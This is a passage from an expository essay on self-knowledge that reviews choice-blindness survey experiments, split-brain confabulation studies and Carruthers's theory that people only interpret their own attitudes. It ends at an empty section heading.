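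Wood (1982) suggests in *The Retrieval of Attitude Relevant Information from Memory* that an attitude inferred from passing cues may not last. Whether that attitude affects later judgements presumably depends on how easily the person can recall her first attitude and the information behind it.

### A survey that changed its own statements

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as harbouring immigrants the government had scheduled for deportation.

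The survey filled two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper that hid reversed versions underneath. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. She later turned back to the first page to discuss three of her answers, and two of the three statements were now the reverse of the ones she had rated. Her marks had not moved, so if she had marked 8 for forbidding large-scale government surveillance of email, she now had an 8 for permitting it.

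Participants read each statement aloud, and the experimenter repeated their position back to them ("so you do agree that...?") before they discussed it. Participants objected on the spot to 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues. Counting people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong raises the figures to 44% and 50%. 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Those who objected assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick.

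Hall and colleagues removed any explicit mention of the ratings from transcripts of participants' explanations, then asked three raters which side each participant had argued for. The raters unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The arguments also matched the reversed answers in strength, so someone whose mild approval had become mild disapproval tended to argue mildly against. The raters' estimates of participants' positions had a correlation of 0.71 with the reversed answers, compared with 0.59 for unaltered answers.

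These arguments make careless reading an unlikely explanation for most of the missed reversals. A participant who had read "permitted" as "forbidden" would have argued for forbidding surveillance. Politeness is also a weak explanation, because participants could say they had ticked the wrong box without accusing the experimenter. But they had good evidence for the false answer, since the mark on the page was their own, and it may have been sensible to trust that mark over their memory.

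The further a rating was from the middle of the scale, the more likely participants were to notice its reversal, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the very ends. They may have noticed reversals of extreme ratings more often because the change was bigger. Reversing a 9 moves it eight points, while reversing a 6 moves it only two. The comparison may therefore understate how easily strong opinions can be changed. Participants who said that their moral opinions were strong in general were no better at noticing reversals.

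### Voters in the last days of a campaign

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) used the method on the streets of Malmö and Lund near the end of Sweden's 2010 general election campaign. Participants marked how they intended to vote on a 100 mm line, from certain support for the Social Democrats and Greens to certain support for the conservative coalition. They then rated 12 policies that divided the coalitions, including petrol tax, nuclear power and unemployment benefit.

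The experimenter watched 113 of the participants fill in the form and secretly completed a second one for each that favoured the other coalition. He hid this second form, which had glue on the back, under his notebook. When he took the original and put the notebook down on it, the false answers stuck over the real ones. On average, he altered 6.8 answers per participant by 36 mm each. He asked participants to justify some of their answers, laid a colour-coded sheet over the form, and counted with them how many answers favoured each side. Finally, he asked again how they meant to vote.

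Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to justify, and 47% corrected none. As a result, 92% had a total that contradicted their original voting intention (or their original answers, if they had been undecided), and all of them accepted it as their own. Neither political engagement nor certainty about their political views made people more likely to correct an answer.

Voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false total, compared with 1.7 mm towards the real total among 47 people who justified their real answers. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the participants with altered answers were willing to consider changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who began undecided and then chose a side. Ten percent switched coalitions, and 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. So about 29%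 gave up a preference they had stated minutes earlier, and on average they had been less certain of it than the people who kept theirs.

A voter who changes her mind in this way may have reported her intention correctly both times. She had just seen what looked like evidence that her own policy opinions favoured the other coalition, so it was reasonable to reconsider her vote. The 22% correction rate is stronger evidence of a mistake, because it concerns the policies themselves, and nobody had given her any argument about nuclear power.

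The change in voting intention may also depend on the place or the procedure. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, reports no such change. Its participants were less confident about reversed answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the reversal.

### How long a false answer lasts

Both Swedish surveys ended by explaining the trick to participants, so they couldn't show whether people would have kept their reversed opinions. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had studied a similar question with faces in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. Forty participants chose between pairs of photographs, and the experimenter sometimes used the card trick to swap the two. Participants chose again from the same pairs, without swaps, and then rated each face separately.

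When participants received the face they had chosen, they chose it again 93% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 57% of the time, or 44% if they had missed the swap. In the final ratings, on a ten-point scale, they rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points above its rival without a swap, but only 0.2 points above it after one. The difference between participants who received the left-hand face of a pair and those who received the right-hand one was 0.73 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider fairly large. These main comparisons include the swaps that people noticed, so they don't depend on selecting the participants with the weakest preferences.

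Looking at the rejected face for longer might alone have made people like it more, so in a second experiment the researchers handed some participants that face for ten seconds without pretending they had chosen it. These participants returned to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for those who thought they had picked the rejected face, which suggests that the false belief affected their later choice.

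All these measurements took place in one session. Taya, Gupta and colleagues also studied preference change with faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014). The effect they found had disappeared a week later.

More of the change persisted in political opinions. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, one with 140 people recruited at Lund University and one with 232 people. Participants rated 12 policy statements on a tablet, along with their confidence in each answer. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved across the middle of the scale. Half of the participants only read the statement and the position shown aloud, while the other half also explained the position. Participants could change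 any answer. They rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week.

Participants corrected 48% of the false answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They had been more confident in their original answers to the questions they corrected (averaging 70 and 77 out of 100 in the two experiments) than to those they let stand (56 and 58). People who did well on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more answers, but people who described themselves as politically involved did not.

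Strandberg and colleagues combined the experiments in one statistical model. Its estimates imply the following average shifts towards the false answer, in millimetres on a 100 mm scale:

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, only stated a position | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it, also explained | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepted it, only stated a position | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it, also explained | 30.3 | 20.2 |

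After accepting a false answer, people were on the opposite side of the scale from their original view 73% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. A week later, they were on the opposite side 41% and 47% of the time, compared with 12% and 17% for unaltered answers.

The tablet chose at random which answers to alter, but participants corrected about half of the alterations. Those who let a false answer stand had been less sure of their opinion, so their opinions might have shifted more anyway. Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids this problem. The difference was 12 to 13 mm after a few minutes. After a week, it was about 5 mm in the first experiment and 7 mm in the second. Alterations that people corrected hardly affected them, so the effect on those who accepted a false answer was probably about twice as large. The change therefore outlasted the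 session, but the lasting effect was smaller than it appears in the table.

The evidence that explaining an opinion strengthens it has a similar weakness. Participants who had to explain corrected about ten percentage points more of the false answers, perhaps because looking for reasons reminded them of what they thought. Those in this group who still accepted a false answer may therefore have had opinions that were unusually easy to change. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, having to explain made no significant difference to how far opinions shifted. People who talked for longer in support of an accepted answer didn't shift further either. But initial confidence barely predicted the size of the shift, which makes it less likely that weak opinions account for the whole difference. Explaining may well have contributed to the change, but the experiments don't establish by how much.

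### Misreported, unsettled or new

Suppose that the canvasser comes back with a form that wrongly lists the voter as opposing the merger of the water boards. She looks at it, agrees that she opposes the merger, and says that it would cost too many jobs. There are three ways to understand her answer:

1. She still wants the bill to pass. She has an attitude and has misreported it, as Kate did about her mother.
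2. She has no settled attitude. She could say that she favoured the merger one day and opposed it the next, without either answer expressing a lasting preference.
3. She has formed a new attitude while thinking about the jobs. Her answer may have been false when she began it, but it is true by the time she finishes.

If she has formed a new attitude, as Shah and Velleman warned can happen, her report is no evidence against direct access to attitudes, since she may know the new attitude as well as she knew the old one. If she has no settled attitude, she was already mistaken when she first told the canvasser that she favoured the bill, unless she meant only that it sounded good at that moment.

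These possibilities lead to different predictions about her behavior once the false form is out of sight. If she has misreported her attitude, her original view should return, and she may show signs of it, such as hesitation or lower confidence, even while she defends the opposite. If her views are unsettled, she should be inconsistent even about answers that nobody has altered. If she has formed a new attitude, she should stick to it.

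The unaltered answers are evidence against the idea that most participants had no settled attitudes. In both of Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, these answers stayed close to their original positions on average for a week. Participants had read some of them aloud in the first session, so they may partly have been repeating what they remembered saying. Between 11% and 17% of the unaltered answers crossed the middle of the scale, so some opinions were probably unsettled, but far too few to explain why participants accepted half of all alterations.

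Hall and colleagues also reject the idea because, they say, it would mean that half the Swedish population had no articulated attitudes about the country's most visible moral issues, and it would cast doubt on most attitude surveys. An unwelcome conclusion can still be true, but this one is stronger than the results require. Someone who misses one reversal may have settled views on the other issues, and the opinions people failed to defend were on average less extreme than those they defended.

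The arguments that people gave for reversed moral opinions are weaker evidence of a new attitude than they seem, because people can argue well for a position they oppose. They show that participants could think of reasons for the other side, as one would expect of adults who follow the news. The shift that remained a week later is better evidence, because by then participants had no false answer in front of them. The essay and busing experiments are also better evidence, because people gave the new opinion as their own and had lost track of the old one. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later US study, likewise reports that false answers made people see themselves as more open to the competing candidate, at least momentarily. Its researchers believe that participants interpret their own survey responses, as Bem's theory would suggest.

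The shift shrank so much within a week that more than half of the accepted answers were no longer on the false side of the scale. A new attitude doesn't explain this. Some participants may have kept their original attitude throughout, reporting the position on the tablet and repeating it a few minutes later. Others may have changed their minds and then changed them back, perhaps because their old reasons came to mind again, as Wood's suggestion implies. We can't tell from a rating a week later which of these happened, though only the first involves a false report of a current attitude.

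Some evidence from the time of the report suggests that participants misreported their attitudes. The Argentine participants' lower confidence could mean that their original opinions still affected them, or people may miss reversals of opinions they were never sure of. Johansson and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment with faces in which participants' pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one, so an unnoticed mismatch doesn't always produce a detectable response.

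About half of the Swedish voters whose voting intention didn't move said they were going by their ideological identity or how they had voted before. When the experimenters revealed the trick, some were relieved, and one said, "pheeew... I'm not a social democrat after all!" These people had accepted false answers about taxes and hospitals while their party loyalty stayed the same. Their relief suggests they had never wanted to be on the other side, but it reveals little about whether they still held their original views on each policy.

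The survey researchers measured later attitudes by asking for another self-report, which is what is in doubt. Hall and colleagues call for work that relates missed reversals to what people do. For example, when a participant has just accepted the reversed statement on surveillance but not yet explained it, an experimenter could offer her a choice between two petitions, one to permit surveillance and one to forbid it. If she signed the petition to forbid it while still saying she wanted it permitted, she would probably be making Kate's mistake. If she signed that petition only when she had not yet explained her answer, and the petition to permit surveillance when she had, the explanation would probably have changed her mind.

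## Split-brain patients and the left-hemisphere interpreter

In a small group of surgical patients, researchers can get false explanations without the deception used in the experiments with swapped photographs and altered surveys. They prompt an action through one half of the patient's brain, then ask him about it aloud. Usually he can answer only with the other half, which controls his speech. He often gives a reason at once, although that half never received the prompt. Michael Gazzaniga, the neuroscientist who ran many of these tests, concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that produces explanations of the person's own actions, which he thinks everyone has.

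### The surgery and the crossed pathways

The corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres in the human brain, connects the two cerebral hemispheres and can let an epileptic seizure spread from one to the other. Surgeons therefore began cutting it in patients with severe epilepsy, hoping to spare one hemisphere so that patients might stay conscious during a seizure. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter recounts in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018) that a neurologist who examined the first patients in the 1940s found very little wrong with them. Gazzaniga and his colleagues began studying a new group in the 1960s and found striking effects by testing each hemisphere separately.

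They could do this because many of the brain's pathways are crossed. When someone looks straight at a point, everything to the left of it goes first to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. This is true of both eyes, so covering one eye doesn't limit a picture to one hemisphere. Instead, the experimenter asks the patient to look at a cross on a screen and briefly shows a picture to one side of it. In most people, the corpus callosum then shares the information between the hemispheres, but in a split-brain patient, the information largely stays in the hemisphere that received it.

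Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, especially the fingers. In most people the left hemisphere produces speech, and the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient often cannot produce any. So a patient can usually name a picture shown on the right but not one shown on the left, even if he can point to a matching object with his left hand.

Schechter describes an experiment that Gazzaniga's supervisor, Roger Sperry, reported in 1968. A dollar sign appeared on the left of the screen and a question mark on the right. The patient said he had seen a question mark. With his eyes closed, he used his left hand to draw what he had seen, and drew a dollar sign. When Sperry asked what he had drawn, he replied without hesitation that it was the question mark. Once such a patient opens his eyes, he quickly corrects himself, but he may say that he doesn't know why he drew a dollar sign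 or that he drew it by mistake.

### The claw, the snow and the shovel

In his autobiographical essay *Michael S. Gazzaniga*, Gazzaniga describes the test that led him to the idea of the interpreter. In the 1970s, he and Joseph LeDoux, then his student, showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, one on each side of the screen, and then asked him to choose related pictures from a set of cards.

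| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Picture it received | Chicken claw | Snow scene |
| Hand it mainly controlled | Right | Left |
| Card that hand chose | Chicken | Snow shovel |
| Could it produce speech? | Yes | No |

Both choices were sensible. The cards were in full view, so P.S. could see what both hands had chosen. When the experimenters asked why he had chosen them, he said it was simple. The claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed."

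The first half of his answer was true, or at least fitted the picture that had guided his right hand. The second half was false, because a picture of snow had guided his left hand. He had connected the shovel to the only picture his left hemisphere had received.

In a few patients, the right hemisphere could also read simple words. The experimenters showed one of these patients the command "laugh" on the left of the screen. He laughed, and when they asked why, he said the researchers kept coming back each month to run their tests, and added, "What a way to make a living!" When the command was "walk", a patient would stand up and start to leave the testing van. When asked where he was going, he might say he was going into the house to get a Coke.

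These answers may have been partly true. A man who notices himself laughing may also find the visiting scientists funny. Someone who has stood up for no reason he knows of may then decide to get a Coke. If he does, he is right about where he is going and wrong only about why he stood up.

In another test, a patient called J.W. used only his right hand. The word "pink" went to his right hemisphere and the word "bottle" to his left, and he had at least ten pictures of bottles to choose from. He pointed to the pink one and explained that pink was a nice colour. Gazzaniga hadn't expected the right hand to respond to a word that had reached only the right hemisphere. This case is less clear than the shovel example because it isn't certain how "pink" influenced the choice.

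### How regularly patients invent reasons

Gazzaniga and LeDoux claim that the left hemisphere regularly explains actions it did not initiate. According to Gazzaniga, split-brain patients understand something about their surgery but never cite it to explain a choice. They treat the left hand's actions as their own and fit them into a theory of why they behave as they do.

The famous answers show that patients can invent a reason, but not how often they do. They don't always invent one. In her blog post *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter considers a patient whose right hemisphere has received the word "KEY" and whose left hand has just pointed to a picture of a key. If the experimenter asks why, he may confabulate, say that he doesn't know, or work out that the word on the left must have been "KEY". P.S. could similarly have inferred from the shovel that the picture on the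 left had something to do with shovels.

Some patients disown what the left hand does. Gazzaniga reports that this happens when they temporarily have trouble controlling the left arm, and that it makes the two-handed test unsuitable. J.W. took the one-handed test on such a day. Changing the test was sensible, but it removes some of the occasions on which a patient would have declined to explain his choice, and a fair estimate of how often patients confabulate would have to count those occasions.

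The questions may also have encouraged patients to invent reasons, because asking a man why he chose a card assumes that he chose it and had a reason. Gazzaniga reports the question differently in his two accounts of the shovel test. In his autobiographical essay, the experimenters ask P.S. why he chose the items. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), they ask why the left hand is pointing to the shovel, which makes it easier to answer "I don't know". Experimenters could check how much the wording matters by telling patients that "I don't know" is acceptable and by asking how sure they are.

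The evidence also comes from very few people, who differ from one another and from the rest of the population. Schechter is confident that only four patients, including P.S. and J.W., have two minds, and thinks it likely that a fifth does. Another patient, N.G., has always shown less division between the hemispheres. Researchers attribute many of these differences to brain injuries from before surgery, and years of severe epilepsy may also have changed how the patients' brains were organised. Gazzaniga concedes in *Scientific American* that his first three cases were unusual, because most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even very simple language. The tests with written commands therefore apply only to exceptional patients. The shovel test needs less language, because the right hemisphere has to match pictures rather than read words.

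### How divided the patients are

The usual account of the shovel test assumes that P.S.'s left hemisphere had no information about the snow. Pinto, Neville and colleagues, in *Split brain* (2017), questioned how completely the operation separates the hemispheres. They confirmed that neither of the two patients they tested could compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But the patients could report that something had appeared on either side, and where, using either hand or words.

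*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes one of Pinto's patients, who matched pictures to a sample better when they appeared on the left and to words better when they appeared on the right. This was true whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or speech. On the traditional account, he should have done badly with anything on the left when he answered with speech or his right hand. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious agent.

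Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, a reply that Gazzaniga co-wrote, offer three other explanations. Some information may cross between the hemispheres through deeper parts of the brain that the surgeons left intact. Either hemisphere may be able to guide either arm for simple pointing. Or one hemisphere may pass information to the other through the patient's own behaviour, which they call cross-cueing. A tiny movement of the eyes or face could signal where a picture was, but signalling what it showed would be much harder. They point out that Pinto's patient could report where a picture on the left had been but not what it was.

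Volz and colleagues also give an example of how a patient might get the right answer indirectly. L.B. could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took steadily longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Pinto and his colleagues objected that, in one of their experiments, patients responded about as fast whether or not information had to cross between the hemispheres. Volz and colleagues reply that these patients had had years to practise, and that Pinto's team did not report reaction times for the tests with spoken answers, where a delay would have been most informative.

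De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto, Volz and Schechter, agree that there is not enough evidence to decide whether a split-brain patient is one conscious agent or two. They also suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they saw something they could not identify or name. They propose an experiment in which a patient chooses one of four options by imagining the activity assigned to it, and researchers use brain imaging to read the choice from each hemisphere. If the hemispheres regularly made different choices, it would be hard to argue that the patient was only one agent.

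Pinto hoped to test more patients, but he says in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) that they are "rapidly decreasing in numbers". A later study of a single patient, *Visual integration across fixation*, found that he could deliberately combine visual information from the two sides, but that his brain did not do so automatically and he was unaware of this. The study interprets this as a unified conscious mind with divided unconscious processing.

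Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, reached the opposite conclusion about three new patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. Gazzaniga was again among the researchers. When an experimenter touched the fingers of a woman called T.J., she could show the place with the same hand in all 26 trials, but she could show the matching place on her other hand in only 4 of 30, no better than guessing. When she held an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing.

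The study is strong evidence that the traditional effects are real in T.J., but it has few trials for the other patients. One of them, N.R., named three of the five objects he held in his left hand. The researchers classed this as a failure because it narrowly missed statistical significance, but a modest ability would be hard to detect in five trials. In the visual test, they asked patients how many fingers an experimenter was holding up, so the results don't contradict Pinto's finding that patients can tell whether something is there and where it is.

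The dispute matters less for the shovel test than for theories of consciousness. P.S. may have been aware of something on the left and may have been one conscious agent, but his answer would still be a guess if he couldn't use the snow scene in speech. The traditional account requires only this inability, and both sides agree that information about what a picture shows crosses between the hemispheres much less easily than information about where it is. The account would be stronger if someone had asked P.S. what he saw on the left before asking about the shovel.

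### From the patients to everyone

Gazzaniga extends the interpreter account to everyone partly on the basis of V.P., a 28-year-old woman. He showed her right hemisphere a film in which one man pushed another off a balcony and threw a firebomb on top of him. An eye tracker switched the film off whenever she moved her eyes towards it. She said she had seen perhaps a white flash, or red trees. When asked whether the film had made her feel anything, she said that maybe she didn't like the room, or that Gazzaniga was making her nervous. She then told an assistant that she liked Dr. Gazzaniga, "but right now I'm scared of him for some reason."

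V.P.'s mistake is more like ordinary ones than P.S.'s is, because her fear evidently reached the hemisphere that controlled her speech. She reported the fear correctly but seems to have been wrong about its cause. Gazzaniga regards her as an extreme case of what happens to everyone when a mood arises and the verbal system attributes it to whatever plausible cause is available. People who haven't had brain surgery can certainly make this mistake, but V.P. made it because the film had gone to only one hemisphere, so her case doesn't establish how often other people do.

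In *Scientific American*, Gazzaniga adds an experiment by George Wolford in which a light appeared at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. People tried to predict each position and were right only 68% of the time. Someone who guesses "top" on a random 80% of trials and "bottom" on the rest would be right this often:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

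Always guessing "top" would have been right 80% of the time. Rats tend to learn this strategy, and so did the right hemispheres of split-brain patients. The left hemisphere looked for a pattern instead, and patients offered theories about it when asked. This supports the idea that the left hemisphere seeks explanations even when there is nothing to explain. However, the theories were about a light, and someone who invents a pattern in a random sequence may still know her own reasons for pressing a button.

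A more basic difficulty is that most people have an intact corpus callosum. An intact one would probably have carried the information about the snow to P.S.'s left hemisphere, and he could have given the right explanation. The shovel test shows what a patient says when that information is missing, but it doesn't show that the same process produces his explanations when the information is available.

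Bekir and colleagues' fourth patient, B.T., makes this difficulty more serious. His surgeons had left about a centimetre at the back of the corpus callosum. Six years later, he could locate touches across his two hands in all ten trials and name four of five objects he held in his left hand. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a brain-imaging study of the same group of patients, also concludes that a small remnant is enough to integrate the hemispheres. If so, patients with no corpus callosum are a poor guide to how much information from the right hemisphere other people can use in speech. To find out whether people with intact brains routinely make up their reasons, researchers have to test such people, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the stocking shoppers.

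### Whose intention P.S. misreported

P.S.'s left hand chose the shovel because of the snow. If the intention behind that choice existed only in his right hemisphere, his left hemisphere had no such intention to report. Schechter treats a similar point about the dollar sign as relatively uncontroversial, namely that the left hemisphere apparently lacked access to the right-hemisphere intentions that caused the drawing. On this view, P.S.'s left hemisphere was guessing at another system's intention, and a wrong guess doesn't show that it lacks direct access to its own intentions. His left hemisphere had guided only the choice of the chicken, which he explained correctly.

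But someone explaining a colleague's choice normally knows he is guessing. P.S. explained both cards in one reply, as if he knew equally well why he had chosen each. If knowing one's reason by introspection felt obviously different from guessing it, he should have noticed the difference when he explained the shovel. His answer is therefore some evidence that people cannot always tell whether the reasons they report are true. It would be stronger evidence if he had also said how sure he was of each explanation.

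Whether he was explaining someone else's choice depends on how many minds and persons there are in a split-brain patient. Schechter sets out three claims that are each attractive but can't all be true:

1. A split-brain patient has two minds.
2. A split-brain patient is one person.
3. Each person has exactly one mind.

Most philosophers reject one of the first two, but Schechter rejects the third. She argues that in patients like P.S. each hemisphere is associated with its own thinker, which has its own experiences and intentions and can think of itself as "I". They are two thinkers because the states of one can affect the other only indirectly, as when the left hemisphere gets information about a word by seeing the left hand point to a picture. But they don't recognise each other, can't tell themselves apart, and both identify with the same human being, so she concludes that they are parts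 of one person.

If Schechter is right, P.S., as a person, had a reason for choosing the shovel and misreported it. Neither of the two thinkers misreported its own reason, because the one that spoke had not made the choice. The case would then count against the claim that persons always know their own reasons, but not against the claim that each mind has direct access to its own states. If Pinto is right and there is only one conscious agent, the intention was presumably P.S.'s own, and his mistake is more like those of people with intact brains, although surgery had cut his intention off from speech.

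This defence of introspection may seem to excuse too much. Ordinary brains also contain parts that the speech system cannot access, and Gazzaniga estimates that 98% of what the brain does happens outside awareness. If a false explanation never counts against self-knowledge when its true cause lies in such a part, then the stocking shoppers were also only guessing about another system, and hardly any false report of reasons would count against it.

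One answer is that an inaccessible process isn't always an attitude. A tendency to prefer whatever is on the right, for example, need not be an intention, belief or desire. The choice of the shovel looks much more like an intentional act, because it required recognising a snow scene, understanding the task and picking a card that fitted. A harder case for introspection would be a person with a connected brain who has such a belief or intention and cannot report it.

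Gazzaniga and Gail Risse came closer to such a case in patients whose hemispheres were still connected. While an anaesthetic kept the left hemisphere asleep, they placed an object in the patient's left hand. Minutes later, when the left hemisphere was awake again, they asked what the object had been. The patients said they had no idea, but seconds later they easily pointed to a matching object with their left hand. So a connected brain can hold a memory that guides a choice but that the person cannot put into words, at least when the memory formed in such unusual circumstances. However, these patients did not confabulate. They had been asked to name an object, whereas P.S. had to explain a choice he could see he had made, and he could connect it to the chicken.

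## Carruthers's case that people only interpret their own attitudes

P.S. could not mention the snow scene because surgery had cut it off from his speech. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that even people with intact brains cannot directly observe their own beliefs, decisions or intentions. Nisbett and Wilson argued this only about the causes of attitudes, but Carruthers extends it to the attitudes themselves, so the voter would have to interpret herself even to know that she favours the merger.

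### One faculty for every mind

Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access theory, described in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, holds that people have a single faculty for attributing attitudes, which psychologists call mindreading, and that they use it on themselves as well as on others. On this theory, the faculty receives only sensory information, which consists of what the person is perceiving and attending to, her mental images and her inner speech. It interprets this information using the same unspoken principles whether the attitudes are her own or someone else's, for example that seeing leads to knowing and that choice reflects preference.

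Suppose the words "good, that will save money" go through the voter's head, along with an image of a smaller water bill. Her mindreading faculty interprets the words as expressing a belief that the merger will save money. It would have interpreted them in much the same way if her sister had said them aloud. Like Katherine at the crib, the voter has some private evidence, but she can learn what she believes only by interpretation.

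She does know directly that the words went through her head, that she is picturing a bill and that her leg aches. According to Rimkevičius's (2020) review of the theory's first ten years, *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, Carruthers also allows that people simply recognise whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, though they can be wrong about which features of a thing please them. But they cannot know directly that they believe, have decided or intend something. Carruthers concludes that hardly any attitudes are conscious and that there is no conscious agency.

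Carruthers regards it as an open empirical question whether people know their own attitudes better than strangers do. In a commentary on his essay, Jordi Fernandez took the "authority" of self-knowledge to mean that people are more reliable about themselves than about others. Carruthers replied that nobody would call a person authoritative for being right about herself 80% of the time and about others 75% of the time. He denies only the stronger claim that other people normally have no standing to correct her. His theory therefore conflicts with peculiar access, but it is compatible with privileged access in Byrne's comparative sense, and so with the finding that the renters described their own priorities better than observers did.

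Fernandez also asked how he could know by interpretation that he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, since he has no behaviour to interpret. Carruthers answers that the question prompts a search of memory, and the speech system puts the result into words. The person then learns what he believes by hearing his own answer, aloud or in his head. This is close to Evans's proposal that people find out what they believe by considering the world rather than their own minds, except that the self-knowledge comes after the answer.

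Suspended judgement is a harder case for Carruthers. Fernandez knows that he neither believes nor disbelieves that the number of stars is even, although he presumably hasn't affirmed or denied it in inner speech. Carruthers's reply doesn't cover this case. Perhaps he could say that a failed search of memory also produces something to interpret, such as the words "no idea" or a feeling of uncertainty.

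If people are always interpreting themselves, we might expect them to notice it sometimes, as they do when a friend says something ambiguous. Carruthers thinks they don't because the mindreading faculty relies on two simplifying rules. The first is that anyone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it, and the second is that anyone who thinks she is not in it is not. Applying these rules to themselves keeps people from doubting their first interpretation. A person's own thoughts also activate the right concepts before she interprets her words. If she has been thinking about money and the words "I need to go to the bank" come to mind, she is unlikely to think they are about a river.

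Carruthers tentatively suggests that people everywhere have these shortcuts. He found that philosophers in the West, ancient China and India all treated self-knowledge as special, and that none of their traditions seems to have produced sceptics about it. Dominic Murphy, who accepts much of the theory, doubts that ordinary people share this view, since they often ask each other, "Is that what you really want?" Carruthers takes the question to mean, "Or are you just saying that?"

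### From false reports to true ones

Carruthers also cites brain imaging, studies of autism and research on learning, but he considers confabulation perhaps the most directly relevant evidence. His argument from confabulation can be set out in seven steps:

1. People sometimes sincerely attribute to themselves attitudes that they do not have.
2. These false self-attributions feel to them like introspection.
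3. The errors follow a pattern. People misread themselves when they have cues of the kind that would lead them to misread someone else.
4. So in these cases they are interpreting themselves with the mindreading faculty.
5. Anyone who thinks that people also introspect their attitudes must say when they introspect and when they interpret, and nobody has given a principled answer that fits the evidence.
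6. If people only ever interpret themselves, the pattern is what we should expect, and we need only one mechanism to explain it.
7. So people probably always interpret their own attitudes, even when they are right.

Carruthers's argument is an inference to the best explanation, meaning that he accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. The argument would be defeated by a better explanation, or by evidence elsewhere that the theory cannot explain. Carruthers accepts this and says that theories should be judged by how well they account for all the evidence.

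Carruthers's main example is a set of experiments in which students write essays against their own views and then report views closer to what they wrote. He points out that they do this only if they think they wrote the essay freely, and only if someone asks for their view. If the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, they play down its importance and don't change their reported opinion. Carruthers infers that they feel bad about what they wrote and give whichever answer makes it seem less harmful. They then hear their own answer and take it to be what they believe. He argues that if they could directly observe their old belief, they would know they were lying and feel worse.

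Murphy thinks the students may have changed their minds and be reporting the new belief correctly. People form beliefs for many bad reasons, and wanting to feel better could be one of them. Carruthers replies that his own explanation is better because Murphy has no account of how a question could erase one belief and create another.

This is only a modest reason to prefer Carruthers's account. Strandberg and colleagues found that part of the shift produced by their altered surveys remained a week later, so accepting a statement may change what a person thinks. Carruthers could agree that this sometimes happens. But the sooner a person's belief changes to match what they said, the less time their report is false, and step 1 of his argument depends on false reports.

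### Whether confabulation feels like introspection

Step 2 matters because a difference in feeling could let Carruthers's opponents meet the demand in step 5. They could say that people introspect when sure of an answer and interpret when they have to search for one. Fiala and Nichols (2009) argue in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection* that something like this difference exists. They note that nobody had asked confabulating people whether they thought they were introspecting.

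The recorded answers often sound hesitant. In Nisbett and Schachter's pill experiment, the student whose answer Nisbett and Wilson called typical began, "Gee, I don't really know." The psychologist Philip Zimbardo gave "I guess maybe you turned the shock down" as a typical answer from another experiment with electric shocks. Thalia Wheatley, who asks people why they did things she had suggested under hypnosis, says they usually start with "I don't know", even if they go on to confabulate. A split-brain patient named Joe said he had seen a hammer but drew a saw, and when asked why, he replied that he didn't know.

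All these people were hesitating over why they had done something, not over what they believed or wanted, so the examples don't show that people are unsure when they misreport an attitude. They may instead show that people find questions about causes difficult, whether or not they answer them correctly. In the Lund experiments, raters judged explanations of swapped faces no less certain than explanations of faces people had chosen. However, the Argentine voters were less confident about their reversed answers, even those they had not corrected.

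Fiala and Nichols call for controlled studies and concede that low confidence would not prove that people introspect. Asking confabulators how they arrived at their answers might not help much either. Another commentator, Georges Rey, notes that people usually have no reason to care whether they are introspecting or interpreting, so they may not know. In his 2011 essay, Carruthers relies mainly on the pattern of errors. If the pattern is real and only his theory explains it, he does not need step 2.

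### The pattern of errors

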